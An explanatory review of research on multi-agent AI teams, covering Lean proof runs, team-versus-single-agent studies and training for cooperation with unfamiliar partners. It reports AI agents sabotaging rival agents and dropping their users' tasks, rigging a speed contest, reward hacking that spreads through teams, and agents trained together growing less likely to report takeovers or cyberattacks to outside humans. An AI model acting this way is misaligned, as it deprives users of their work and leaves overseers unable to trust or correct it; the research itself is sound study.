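After the agents found the proof, GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language for writing proofs in enough detail for software to verify them. The check settled whether the proof was correct without requiring all the agents to agree, regardless of how many had contributed or how well they had understood each other.

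The run shows that thousands of copies can work productively on one problem, but it shows less about why. OpenAI reports very little about dead ends or duplicated work, and doesn't describe the roles or rules inside the groups. OpenAI spent "millions of dollars" on the run, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Nobody tested whether 100 agents with the same amount of computing would also have found the proof.

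### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem shows more clearly what happens without a good structure. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, so in August 2026 the agents already had a proof to follow. They had to write out every step in Lean.

Anthropic reports that in several failed early attempts, the agents made some progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. After the agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform designed for this kind of work, dozens of them finished the proof in 11 days, proving about 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of Lean.

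DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind Prove2Me, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent posts a statement that the project needs. If the statement is too hard to prove directly, an agent splits it into smaller ones and shows that they imply it. The platform records these links, so any agent can look up which unproved statements are ready for work. It keeps each statement and its proof in separate files, so many agents can work without editing the same file. It also stores a plain-language description of each statement, which helps agents find and reuse results.

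The humans wrote no mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the goal. They sometimes commented on priorities, for instance by asking the agents to finish an important theorem soon. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, shows the agents correcting each other. On the third day, one agent pointed out a false claim in another's proof plan, and the other checked the objection and dropped the plan. On the fourth day, an agent found that another had estimated a few days for a lemma that depended on a much harder theorem, which the project had estimated would take months.

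Lean couldn't catch every such mistake. It can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but it can't show in advance that a statement is false. So other agents usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones.

Lean removed much of the need for trust and shared understanding. An agent that uses another's theorem needs to know exactly what the theorem states, but not how the other agent proved it or whether that agent is reliable. By contrast, the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to some 15,000 pages, according to Scientific American, spread over hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. Without a machine check, anyone building on such a proof has to rely on the judgement of the people who wrote and reviewed it.

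A platform of this kind can also coordinate much smaller teams. *Prove2Me* (2026), by Chen, Marwaha and colleagues, proposes that members of the public contribute their own agents to shared projects. In a small trial, Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to prove in Lean that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents collaborated only through the platform and finished in three days.

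#### A thousand agents without the platform

Anthropic later repeated the Fermat proof with a newer model, without Prove2Me and without a researcher steering the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers running an early version of that model. The team finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

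The lead was told to split the problem and assign the parts. The helpers were told to expect work from the lead and to ask if a task was unclear. All the agents could use a shared database, and they chose to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work there. Each agent also had its own copy of the proof files and could ask to merge changes into the main version, where a grader checked the submitted proofs. The team got no further guidance on how to organise itself.

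The main difficulty Zhang and colleagues report was that a single computer shared by all the agents reached its limits at about 100 agents. The researchers had to stop or restart more than half of their 100-agent runs. They solved this by giving each agent a separate virtual machine.

The second team doesn't clearly show that a more capable model needs less structure, because it still had a lead, a database that could handle many simultaneous claims, and an automatic grader. It also received 47 lemmas that the earlier project had proved, the necessary definitions, and a list of 60 statements, 59 of which were milestones on the way to the theorem. Those milestones partly divided the problem for the second team, while the first team had to divide it largely by itself. The second team also had far more agents, so the two runs can't show how much of the improvement came from the model.

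A good structure doesn't guarantee success. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public attempt to resolve P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Every claim has to pass the proof checker Lean. After about 20 hours the agents had 457 checked lemmas, but this didn't show that an answer was any closer. Lean can prevent false steps, but the agents still have to choose steps that help answer the question.

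### When does a team beat one agent?

The mathematical runs had no control groups. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams across 260 combinations of model, task and team layout. They gave each team and each single agent the same tools and the same total number of steps, so a single agent could take more steps than any one member of a team.

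They tested four layouts. In an *independent* team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them. A *centralised* team has an orchestrator, and a *decentralised* team lets every agent talk to every other. A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator but also allows some direct conversation between agents. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change from it with the best and worst layouts.

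| Task | Single agent (%) | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +80.8%, centralised | +57%, independent |
| Searching the web | 31.8 | +9.2%, decentralised | −35%, independent |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | +5.6%, decentralised | −11%, independent |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | −39.1%, hybrid | −70.0%, independent |

In financial analysis, agents could research different aspects of a company at the same time, but in Minecraft each action needed to make an object depended on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although the recipe took no time to look up and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used up its steps on messages about a job that one agent could finish in three turns.

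Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent's success rate on a task exceeded about 45%. However, decentralised teams did better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time. The two tasks with the largest effects also differed in how easily they could be divided, and six tasks are too few to separate the effect of divisibility from that of the single agent's success rate. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old, so the 45% figure may not apply to current models.

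Orchestrators helped contain mistakes. By a measure that estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures, errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. But the share of tasks that a team got wrong was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's.

#### More agents on easily divided work

Searching software for security flaws is easy to divide, because one agent can miss a flaw without spoiling another's work. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview searched 15 software projects, shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each assigned part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million.

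The team found about three times as many flaws per token as the separate agents, mainly because it was free to choose where to look. The separate agents had to concentrate on the core code, while about half of the team's findings lay outside it. Within the core, the two methods were about equally efficient. The team's members also built tools for themselves and began to specialise in certain kinds of flaw.

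Adding agents can become wasteful even when the work is suitable. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in several web development tasks, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that, both total and per-agent use rose. These figures don't measure the quality of the applications, so a larger team could still be worthwhile if it built better ones.

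#### What goes wrong

In an earlier study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of teams at work, using seven frameworks. They read 150 records closely and identified 14 kinds of failure, which they grouped into problems with the system's design, misalignment between agents, and problems with checking the result. Better design can address a badly specified role or a missing check, but agents also have to use the information their teammates give them. The tests included older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the list is a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often it happens today.

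### Telling agents their roles or enforcing a rule

Anthropic came closer to comparing ability with structure by asking groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. All the groups had a forum and a shared code repository. One set of instructions was only to form teams and work together, another prescribed teams such as programming and art direction, and a third appointed one agent as chief executive.

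The choice of model mattered much more than the instructions, which made little difference. In teams of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 submitted 876 sets of changes and Opus 4.6 submitted 980, but few were merged, often because they conflicted. Teams of newer models merged most of their work. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did this by mostly keeping to their own files, while Sonnet 5 agents managed it even though they edited shared files. The games were bad with every model and every set of instructions, so working together smoothly did not make up for poor judgement about games.

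This result suggests that agents' ability matters more than their assigned roles, but it doesn't cover rules that software enforces. An agent can't merge code that a program rejects, even if it can ignore an instruction to obey the chief executive.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of remedy where several users' agents shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four environments, groups did worse with a separate agent for each user than with one agent serving everyone. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents that shared a budget. Blocking agents from ordering food until they had read their messages rescued more of the failed orders than rerunning them did. The agents could already read their messages, but some did so in time only when the software required it.

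#### Teams that make their own rules

More capable agents can sometimes supply a missing rule themselves. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With no rule about whose version should win, agents of every model tested began to sabotage each other, for example by writing scripts that repeatedly shut down a rival's program.

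Copies of Mythos 5 ended the conflict with a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to hold a speed contest and let the winner keep the program. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that seemed neutral but would favour that language. The losers gave up the tasks their users had set, so the agents' own rule ended the conflict, but most users didn't get what they wanted.

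Ability also mattered when no agent had a reason to compete. Anthropic divided facts among groups of four agents so that the facts they all knew favoured the wrong choice, while facts that only one agent knew pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups of other Claude models.

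### Cheating that spreads through a team

Shared records let agents build on each other's work, but they can also spread bad habits. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied one such habit in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. *Reward hacking* means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work properly.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Agents were told not to write code that merely produced the expected answer, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' code, usually labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

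The table shows how often agents running GPT-5.6 Luna broke the rule. The figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Situation | Agents that cheated (%) |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7 |
| Record contains only honest work | 4 |
| Record contains a teammate's accepted cheat | 94 |
| Record says an audit reversed the acceptance | 68 |
| An AI reviewer has judged the cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34 |
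| New problem, after seeing an accepted cheat on the last one | 70 |
| New problem, after seeing an empty record on the last one | 32 |

In the first round of one experiment, 33% of team members cheated even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team members cheated when it was missing. The agents apparently took this description of the check as permission to pass it any way they could.

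Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. That comparison alone doesn't prove the neighbours caused the cheating, since seeing honest code fail also led some agents to cheat. The experiments that changed only the contents of the record are stronger evidence that agents copied each other.

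This copying resembles successful coordination, because the agents noticed what their teammates were doing, did the same, and settled on a common approach. But their instructions required a different one. Agreement between copies is therefore weak evidence that a team is pursuing its assigned goal, even when the agents have learned from each other and an automatic check has accepted their work.

The habit of cheating depended largely on what the agents could still read. It carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. But when fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% that cheated after an empty record. When the agents in the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. Starting a new copy may therefore remove the habit, provided the copy isn't given the record that caused it.

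Warnings worked best before the check had approved a cheat. After a chat message explained that the test was faulty, 20% of agents cheated if a teammate's cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record had labelled it as accepted. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings from honest agents and 30% without them.

The model mattered too. Of 84 Claude Opus 5.5 agents that saw an accepted cheat, none copied it and all reported the faulty test. The experiments show that teams given the same rules can behave very differently depending on the model, and that one faulty test can spread cheating through a team whose members rarely cheat alone. They don't measure how often cheating would spread in ordinary use, because Vaid usually planted the first cheat and most of the experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna. The Fermat team relied just as heavily on an automatic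 check, but that check was sound.

### Separating ability from structure

Part of what a group achieves is due to its norms, as Ngo argued, and an experiment could measure how much. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) distinguishes expanding what agents can do from changing how many there are or how they are organised. The large runs of 2026 usually changed both. A fair test would run a strong and a weak model, each with and without the rules, keeping the number of agents, the communication tools and the total computing the same.

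Suppose a strong team completes 90% of a project with its rules and 80% without them, while a weak team completes 70% with the same rules and 20% without. The rules would add 10 points for the strong team and 50 for the weak one. A weak team with rules would do almost as well as a strong team without them, but better models would gradually make the rules less important. If both teams fell to 20% without the rules, the strong team's greater ability would not make up for their absence. If the weak team did badly even with the rules, it would lack the ability to use them.

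The Fermat runs cover part of this comparison. The early attempts without Prove2Me failed, the attempt with it succeeded, and a newer model later succeeded without it. This fits the idea that stronger agents need less help, but the newer team had the milestones, the lead and the database. Of the runs not yet done, the most informative would give Claude Fable 5.2 only the final theorem and a way to send messages. Another useful run would give an older model everything the team of 1,000 had.

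Experimenters should remove the rules one at a time, first the lead, then the task list, then the tests that control merging. Agents may rebuild what is missing, as the second Fermat team did when it used a general database to keep track of tasks. Experimenters should record when this happens, because a team that creates its own task list still relies on structure, but that structure comes from its members' ability.

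Such experiments use many tokens: Paliskara and colleagues needed about 3.4 billion to run 74 scenarios once with teams of Claude Opus 5, or roughly 46 million per scenario. A smaller version could use teams of ten and two kinds of task, one with a reliable automatic check, like a proof in Lean, and one that needs judgement, like designing a game. If removing the task list hurt both kinds of team equally but removing the lead hurt only the game designers, developers would have evidence that a reliable check can replace the lead but not the task list.

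## How far are current systems untrained, and does training with partners carry over?

A thousand agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 proved Fermat's Last Theorem with little guidance on how to organise themselves, and GPT-6 Astra's programs worked well with unfamiliar programs. These results answer Ngo's question only if the models had not already practised with other agents. Developers train a language model in several stages, and each stage may teach part of what the model needs to work in a team.

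### What each stage may teach

Pretraining on human text teaches a model the conventions and phrases that people use when they work together. Recent text presumably includes published logs of AI agents working together, so a model's pretraining data may contain examples of AI teamwork even if its developer never put it in a team.

Developers then train the model on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers. This teaches it to follow instructions, which helps an agent that takes orders from an orchestrator, but it may also make the model check its understanding less often. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2024), Shaikh and colleagues found that language models ask fewer clarifying questions and acknowledge less than people do, and that training on human preferences reduced these behaviours further. A likely reason is that someone rating a single reply prefers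 an answer over a clarifying question.

In the next stage, the model usually does tasks alone, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The model learns to plan, use tools and test its own work. Anthropic observes that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, making a clear request and getting a clear result, but struggle when they have to treat each other as lasting colleagues with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Solo training would produce this pattern, because a tool such as a search engine requires nothing in return and has no plans that could conflict with the agent's.

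Solo training may still include some practice in discussion. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) cites a finding by Kim and others that reasoning models rewarded only for accuracy develop varied internal personas. A model that argues with itself practises proposing, objecting and conceding. But its personas all share the same context, so it gets no practice in finding out what a partner has read.

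### What developers disclose about training with other agents

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives the clearest published account of a large model trained to manage other agents. In its method, called parallel-agent reinforcement learning, an orchestrator can create subagents that run on earlier saved versions of the model. Training updates only the orchestrator and keeps the subagents' weights fixed.

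The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

*r* = *λ*₁ × *r*(parallel) + *λ*₂ × *r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

The first term is a bonus for creating subagents, without which the orchestrator may end up doing everything itself. That bonus alone would encourage it to launch many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the middle term rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The last term measures success on the task. *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ shrink to zero during training, so that in the end only success on the task counts.

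The Kimi Team also limits time in a way that favours an even division of work. Each stage counts as the orchestrator's steps plus those of its slowest subagent. If the orchestrator spends one step on delegating and three subagents take 4, 6 and 10 steps, the stage counts as 11 steps. Dividing the same 20 subagent steps into 7, 7 and 6 would reduce the count to 8. The prompts never tell the model to work in parallel, but many of the tasks are too large for one agent to finish within its limits.

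On wide searches, the trained swarm worked up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent and raised F1, a score that rewards finding more of the right items and including fewer wrong ones, from 72.8% to 79.0%. Neither comparison shows how well an untrained orchestrator would have managed the same subagents. In *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests models as orchestrators, Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Running many subagents at once is evidently easier to teach than dividing a job so that they don't wait for each other or repeat work.

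According to Kimi's own page, Moonshot's K2.5 can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, reports that K2.5's successor, K2.6, can use 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, and that Moonshot has previewed groups that include other companies' agents.

OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed much less by 4 May 2026, when Zhang's review ends. Their public material on Codex and Claude Code describes agents working in parallel, but doesn't disclose whether reinforcement learning rewarded them for coordinating. The review leaves the question open for newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. These models' good results with unfamiliar partners are therefore weak evidence about models that never trained with other agents.

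Kimi K2.5's orchestrator clearly falls outside Ngo's case. Its subagents are closer to that case, because this stage of training never adjusted them for the teamwork they took part in.

### Who deserves the credit?

Moonshot kept the subagents fixed partly because of the credit problem Ngo raised in *AGIs as collectives*. Whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which subagents did well, so if the orchestrator and subagents all learned from that result, training could reward mistakes and punish good work.

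Ngo took his example from a 2017 paper by Sunehag and colleagues on value-decomposition networks. Suppose two robots share a reward of 10 when one carries boxes and the other stands still. When the idle robot tries to help, it gets in the way at first and the reward falls to 7. With practice, the two could earn 16. But the training algorithm compares 7 with the usual 10 and makes the idle robot less likely to try again, so the robot never gets the practice it needs.

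Sunehag and colleagues gave each agent its own learning signal by estimating the team's future reward as a sum of separate values, one for each agent, based on what that agent sees and does. Training adjusts these values until their sum matches the reward the team receives. The method assumes that the agents' contributions roughly add up, which fails if, for example, two robots have to lift a box together and neither achieves anything alone.

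Another approach is to compare the team's result with a counterfactual estimate of what it would have earned if one agent had acted differently. In principle, this could show whether a particular message helped. Zhang collected 84 works related to training teams of language models and found only one that explicitly estimates a single message's credit this way. There are therefore few established ways to reward an agent in training for asking one well-timed question.

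In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) tried the simplest solution, giving every agent the same credit. They trained a model with 120 billion parameters to run small organisations, in which a chief executive can hire up to eight specialists. All the agents run on the same model, share files and a message board, and can read each other's full record of work. Training then strengthens or weakens everything the agents wrote, depending on how well the organisation did as a whole. A deadline gives the agents a reason to work in parallel.

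This worked across 147 training environments without estimating how much each agent contributed. Over many attempts, helpful behaviour appears more often in organisations that do well, so a crude signal can be enough. It probably also helps that a language model starts out fairly competent, so its first attempts at a role are less likely than an untrained robot's to ruin the other agents' work.

Zarov and colleagues compare the shared weights to a gene pool, in which training reinforces the specialist roles that succeed. Copies trained this way have been selected for helping each other, unlike copies of a model trained alone.

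### How practice with copies can spoil play with strangers

Agents that train together can settle on private codes that fail with new partners, as in the lever game and Hanabi. Joint training doesn't correct this, because the agents never train with a partner that interprets their signals differently.

Agents can also come to depend on a partner's habits that aren't signals, such as always waiting at a doorway. Davidson and colleagues similarly warn in *The Collaboration Gap* that agents that develop a communication channel for one environment may be incompatible with new partners or environments. Vaithilingam Sudhakar (2024) adds in *Multi-Agent Language Models* that agents trained for two-player Hanabi fail in three-player games, even when the same algorithm trained them all.

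Language models trained together may develop private habits too. *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs*, by Ben Burtenshaw, Kashif Rasul and colleagues (2026), describes a recipe in which four agents each hold one number and have to exchange messages until one of them can submit the whole list in order. All four run on Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They share a reward for success, minus a penalty for the text they produce.

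According to oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese summary of the recipe, the teams' success rate rose from 6.6% to 82.3% over 75 rounds of training, while the text each team produced fell by 37%. Untrained teams that had eight attempts at each problem succeeded 37.5% of the time and used about 13 times as much text as a trained team. The trained teams may write less because they drop useless chatter, or because they use a shorthand that only they understand. Replacing one of a trained team's four agents with an untrained model would help to tell which.

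### Training for partners nobody has met

Researchers who study zero-shot coordination have developed several ways to avoid private codes. Each makes a different assumption about what strangers have in common.

#### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, randomly relabels the partner's options during training in ways that leave the game unchanged. In the lever game, the nine levers worth 1.0 are interchangeable. If both players have learned to choose the fourth, relabelling may turn the partner's choice into any of the nine, so they match one time in nine and average about 0.11. The lever worth 0.9 is the only one of its kind, so relabelling can't change it, and two players who choose it always score 0.9. Training therefore teaches players to choose that lever.

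Other-Play looks for the policy *π* with the highest average of *J*(*π*, *φ*(*π*)), where *J* is the reward of two policies playing together and *φ* is a random relabelling that preserves the rules. In Hanabi, for instance, the method shuffles the colours, because a hint about red should work the same way as a hint about blue.

The designer has to know these symmetries in advance, which is easy for a card game but hard for an office task. Removing arbitrary labels also does not always leave one best policy. In the two-round lever game, "repeat your first choice" and "switch to the other lever" both work under any relabelling, so separate training runs can still settle on incompatible rules. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* proposes adding a tie-breaking step for such cases. Other-Play also discards shared meaning, such as the alphabetical order that helped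 language models in Tiny Hanabi Fixed.

#### Off-belief learning

In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Hu and colleagues changed how an agent interprets its partner's moves. The agent assumes that all past moves came from a simple policy that everyone knows, such as choosing at random, but that everyone will play well from now on. A move then reveals only what the rules of the game guarantee. For example, a hint that a card is red can't also mean "throw away your oldest card".

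In Cat and Dog, the method has Bob assume that Alice set the light at random. He therefore learns nothing about the animal from the light, so he declines to guess. Alice can work this out, so she removes the wall. Separate training runs should reach the same answer because none of the reasoning depends on an accidental habit.

Both sides need to start from the same simple policy, and the agent needs an accurate model of the game to work out what that policy's moves would reveal. The resulting play can be too literal, since people often mean more by a hint than it states. Useful conventions begin to appear when researchers repeat the process, using the policy from each round as the starting assumption for the next. But a player trained for one round may misread a partner trained for three, so strangers must also agree on the number of rounds.

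#### Varied partners

*Fictitious co-play*, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, relies on experience instead. Researchers train many agents separately by self-play and save versions from early, middle and late in training. They then train a new agent with all these versions as fixed partners. The early versions play badly and the late ones follow different conventions, so the new agent has to cope with both weak play and unfamiliar conventions.

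The method assumes that the collection contains partners similar to those the agent will meet. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how this assumption can fail. Four agents start in the middle of a five-by-five grid and must each reach a different one of four goals. They can divide the goals in 4! = 24 ways, and a collection of separately trained partners may include only a few of these ways.

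Kang and colleagues propose *state-blocked coordination*, which forces partners to differ. The method picks certain situations, such as standing on a particular square, and penalises the partners during their training for coming near them, so they must find another way to finish the task. It then trains the main agent in the original game, both with copies of itself and with these partners, without telling it what they are avoiding. It gradually stops penalising essential situations, such as picking up a plate in a cooking game, because partners who avoid those are useless.

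The table shows average rewards on the four-goal task over ten training runs.

| Training method | With copies of itself | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 990 | 77 |
| Fictitious co-play | 987 | 236 |
| Partners trained to behave more variedly | 960 | 128 |
| Partners produced by a generative model | 943 | 146 |
| Partners that sometimes act at random | 990 | 131 |
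| State-blocked coordination | 982 | 957 |

Practice with partners can evidently carry over very well to strangers, provided the partners differ in the right way. The agents in the last column came from separate runs of the same method, so they represent the case where several companies have agreed on a training recipe. Kang and colleagues also tuned the method for each environment and trained for 30 million steps. In the earlier Overcooked and Yokai results, the newest coding agents beat specialised methods without practising with partners, but they did not do so in Hanabi.

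#### Adapting during the meeting

An agent can also work out what its partner is doing while they play. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) adds a small statistical program to a language model that plays cooking games with unfamiliar partners. The program lists what the partner might be doing, such as fetching onions or washing plates, and updates the probability of each possibility after every visible move. If a move contradicts the most likely explanation, the program interrupts the model and prompts it for a new plan.

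Goel and colleagues built the program because a model can have a correct view of its partner and still follow an outdated plan, a problem they call the *belief-action gap*. The program greatly reduced the gap in the two kitchens they focus on. Simpler rules, such as replanning at regular intervals, could earn similar rewards, but only by replanning more than 100 times a game, about a hundred times as often as the program. The program judges the partner's moves by how the agent itself would do each job, so it could misread a partner who does familiar jobs in an unfamiliar way. The language model needed no extra training, which supports the view that models can adapt to strangers but don't reliably do so unprompted.

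### Does the practice carry over to new tasks?

An agent may learn to work with strangers at one task but be unable to cooperate at another, or learn many tasks with copies of itself but fail with everyone else. Most experiments on language models test them on new tasks.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B on three games in which players talk, coordinate with teammates and try to work out who has which hidden role. The model learned first from examples and then by reinforcement learning, with the outcome of each game as the reward. Training raised its win rate against the much larger Gemma-3-27B from 33% to 81% on those games and from 39% to 54% on three similar games it had not trained on. The gain on new games was a little under a third of the gain on familiar ones. Prompting alone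 added only about 6 points. But a higher win rate can come from deceiving opponents as well as from helping teammates, so these figures don't measure cooperation alone.

Zarov and colleagues tested Avalon-M1 on 16 benchmarks outside its training. After 200 steps of joint training, the average score of its organisations had risen from 46.3% to 51.8%. The trained model also did better as an organisation than alone on 12 of the 16, by 3.6 points on average. On a benchmark of difficult mathematical proofs, an organisation with up to eight specialists scored 39.0%, compared with 23.8% for a single agent. Organisations did not help with programming.

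Much of that advantage came from doing more work. A single agent allowed to produce as much text as a whole organisation achieved about four fifths of the gain, and eight independent agents with a program to select the best answer did about as well as an organisation. The organisation's main advantage was speed, since it reached similar scores in about a third of the time the single agent took.

The way the organisations worked also changed. Agents reviewed a colleague's work in 40% of attempts early on and in 67% later. The share of opening plans that divided a project by component fell from 71% to 36%, as more organisations gave building, testing and reviewing to different agents. These habits also appeared on the unfamiliar benchmarks, which is better evidence of transfer than higher scores, which could have come from greater general ability.

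The agents also developed less welcome habits during training. Zarov and colleagues put them in three situations where they ought to alert a human. Nearly all continued to refuse harmful actions throughout training, but in two of the situations, a takeover and a cyberattack, they became less likely to report the problem to people outside the organisation. The researchers suspect this happened because training never rewarded outside reporting, though they didn't test that explanation. Shared rewards also didn't make the agents reliably cooperative when their interests conflicted, and cooperation in those cases still depended on incentives and enforcement.

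#### Learning to cooperate by working out who the partner is

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents directly in a setting where their interests conflict. The agents are small neural networks, not language models, and play 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma, each for its own reward. The partner is another learning agent in half the games and follows a fixed strategy in the other half. Each fixed strategy consists of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nobody tells the agent which kind of partner it has.

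The agents learned to cooperate with each other only when they trained with varied partners and had to identify each partner from its behaviour. They ended up defecting if they trained only with another learner or if the researchers told them who the partner was.

Weis and colleagues traced the result through a series of experiments. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to study its partner during a game and adapt. This made it open to extortion, because a partner that rewarded and punished it at the right moments could push it into cooperating on unfair terms. A new agent trained against this one learned to extort it in this way. When two of these extorting agents played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training strengthened this effect.

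Weis and colleagues expect the method to extend to language models, because these also adapt to what they read during a conversation. So far it has worked in one simple game, and the learners that cooperated had trained alongside each other. This shows that varied practice can create cooperation, but not yet that the cooperation carries over to a learner from another company.

#### New partners for language models

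Language models trained to manage other models come closer to working with unfamiliar partners. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning to divide problems, write instructions and decide which models see each other's work. Its developer, Sakana AI, gave it a pool of much stronger models, including GPT-5. It sends a simple factual question to one model, but may divide a hard programming problem among planners, programmers and checkers.

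The Conductor shows that a model can learn to manage partners unlike itself. But a manager that gives orders and collects answers needs less from its partners than a colleague does, and partners it has trained with are no longer new to it. Avalon-M1's organisations and the four number-sorting agents consist entirely of copies of one another, so their results support transfer to new tasks or problems but do not test transfer to new partners.

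### Comparing models that differ only in their practice

The comparison between Avalon-M1 and Nemotron 3 Super comes closest to separating the effect of practice from that of ability, because both models started from the same pretrained weights. Working as an organisation helped Avalon-M1 on 12 of 16 benchmarks and lowered Nemotron's scores on 12 of 16. But Nemotron's training after pretraining also differed in other ways, and Nemotron had never used this message board, so some of Avalon-M1's advantage may come from familiarity with the software.

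A cleaner test would be to take one model after assistant training and train it further in three ways. One version would do tasks alone. Another would do the same tasks with copies of itself, each holding part of the information. The third would do them with changing partners, such as older versions of itself and other companies' models. All three would get the same amount of compute, and the comparison would be between versions that do equally well alone. Each kind of training would need several independent runs, because a private code shows up only when agents from different runs are paired.

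The researchers would then test every version with the same unfamiliar partners, from developers whose models were not used in the training, over a message system that none of the versions had used. They would also test each version with copies of itself, and run both tests on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of task. If the version trained with copies improved with them but got worse with unfamiliar partners, it would have learned habits that work only with copies. If only the version trained with varied partners did better with unfamiliar partners on unfamiliar tasks, cooperation would be a skill that has to be trained but carries over to new partners and tasks. If the version trained alone did just as well, general ability would be enough. The researchers should also test that version with a one-sentence reminder to check what its partner knows, since the reminder might help as much as training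 with partners.

A small version with ten runs of each kind of training might cost about $1,500, since Burtenshaw and colleagues' recipe takes about five hours and costs roughly $50 per run. A result from such a small model might not hold for the largest ones.
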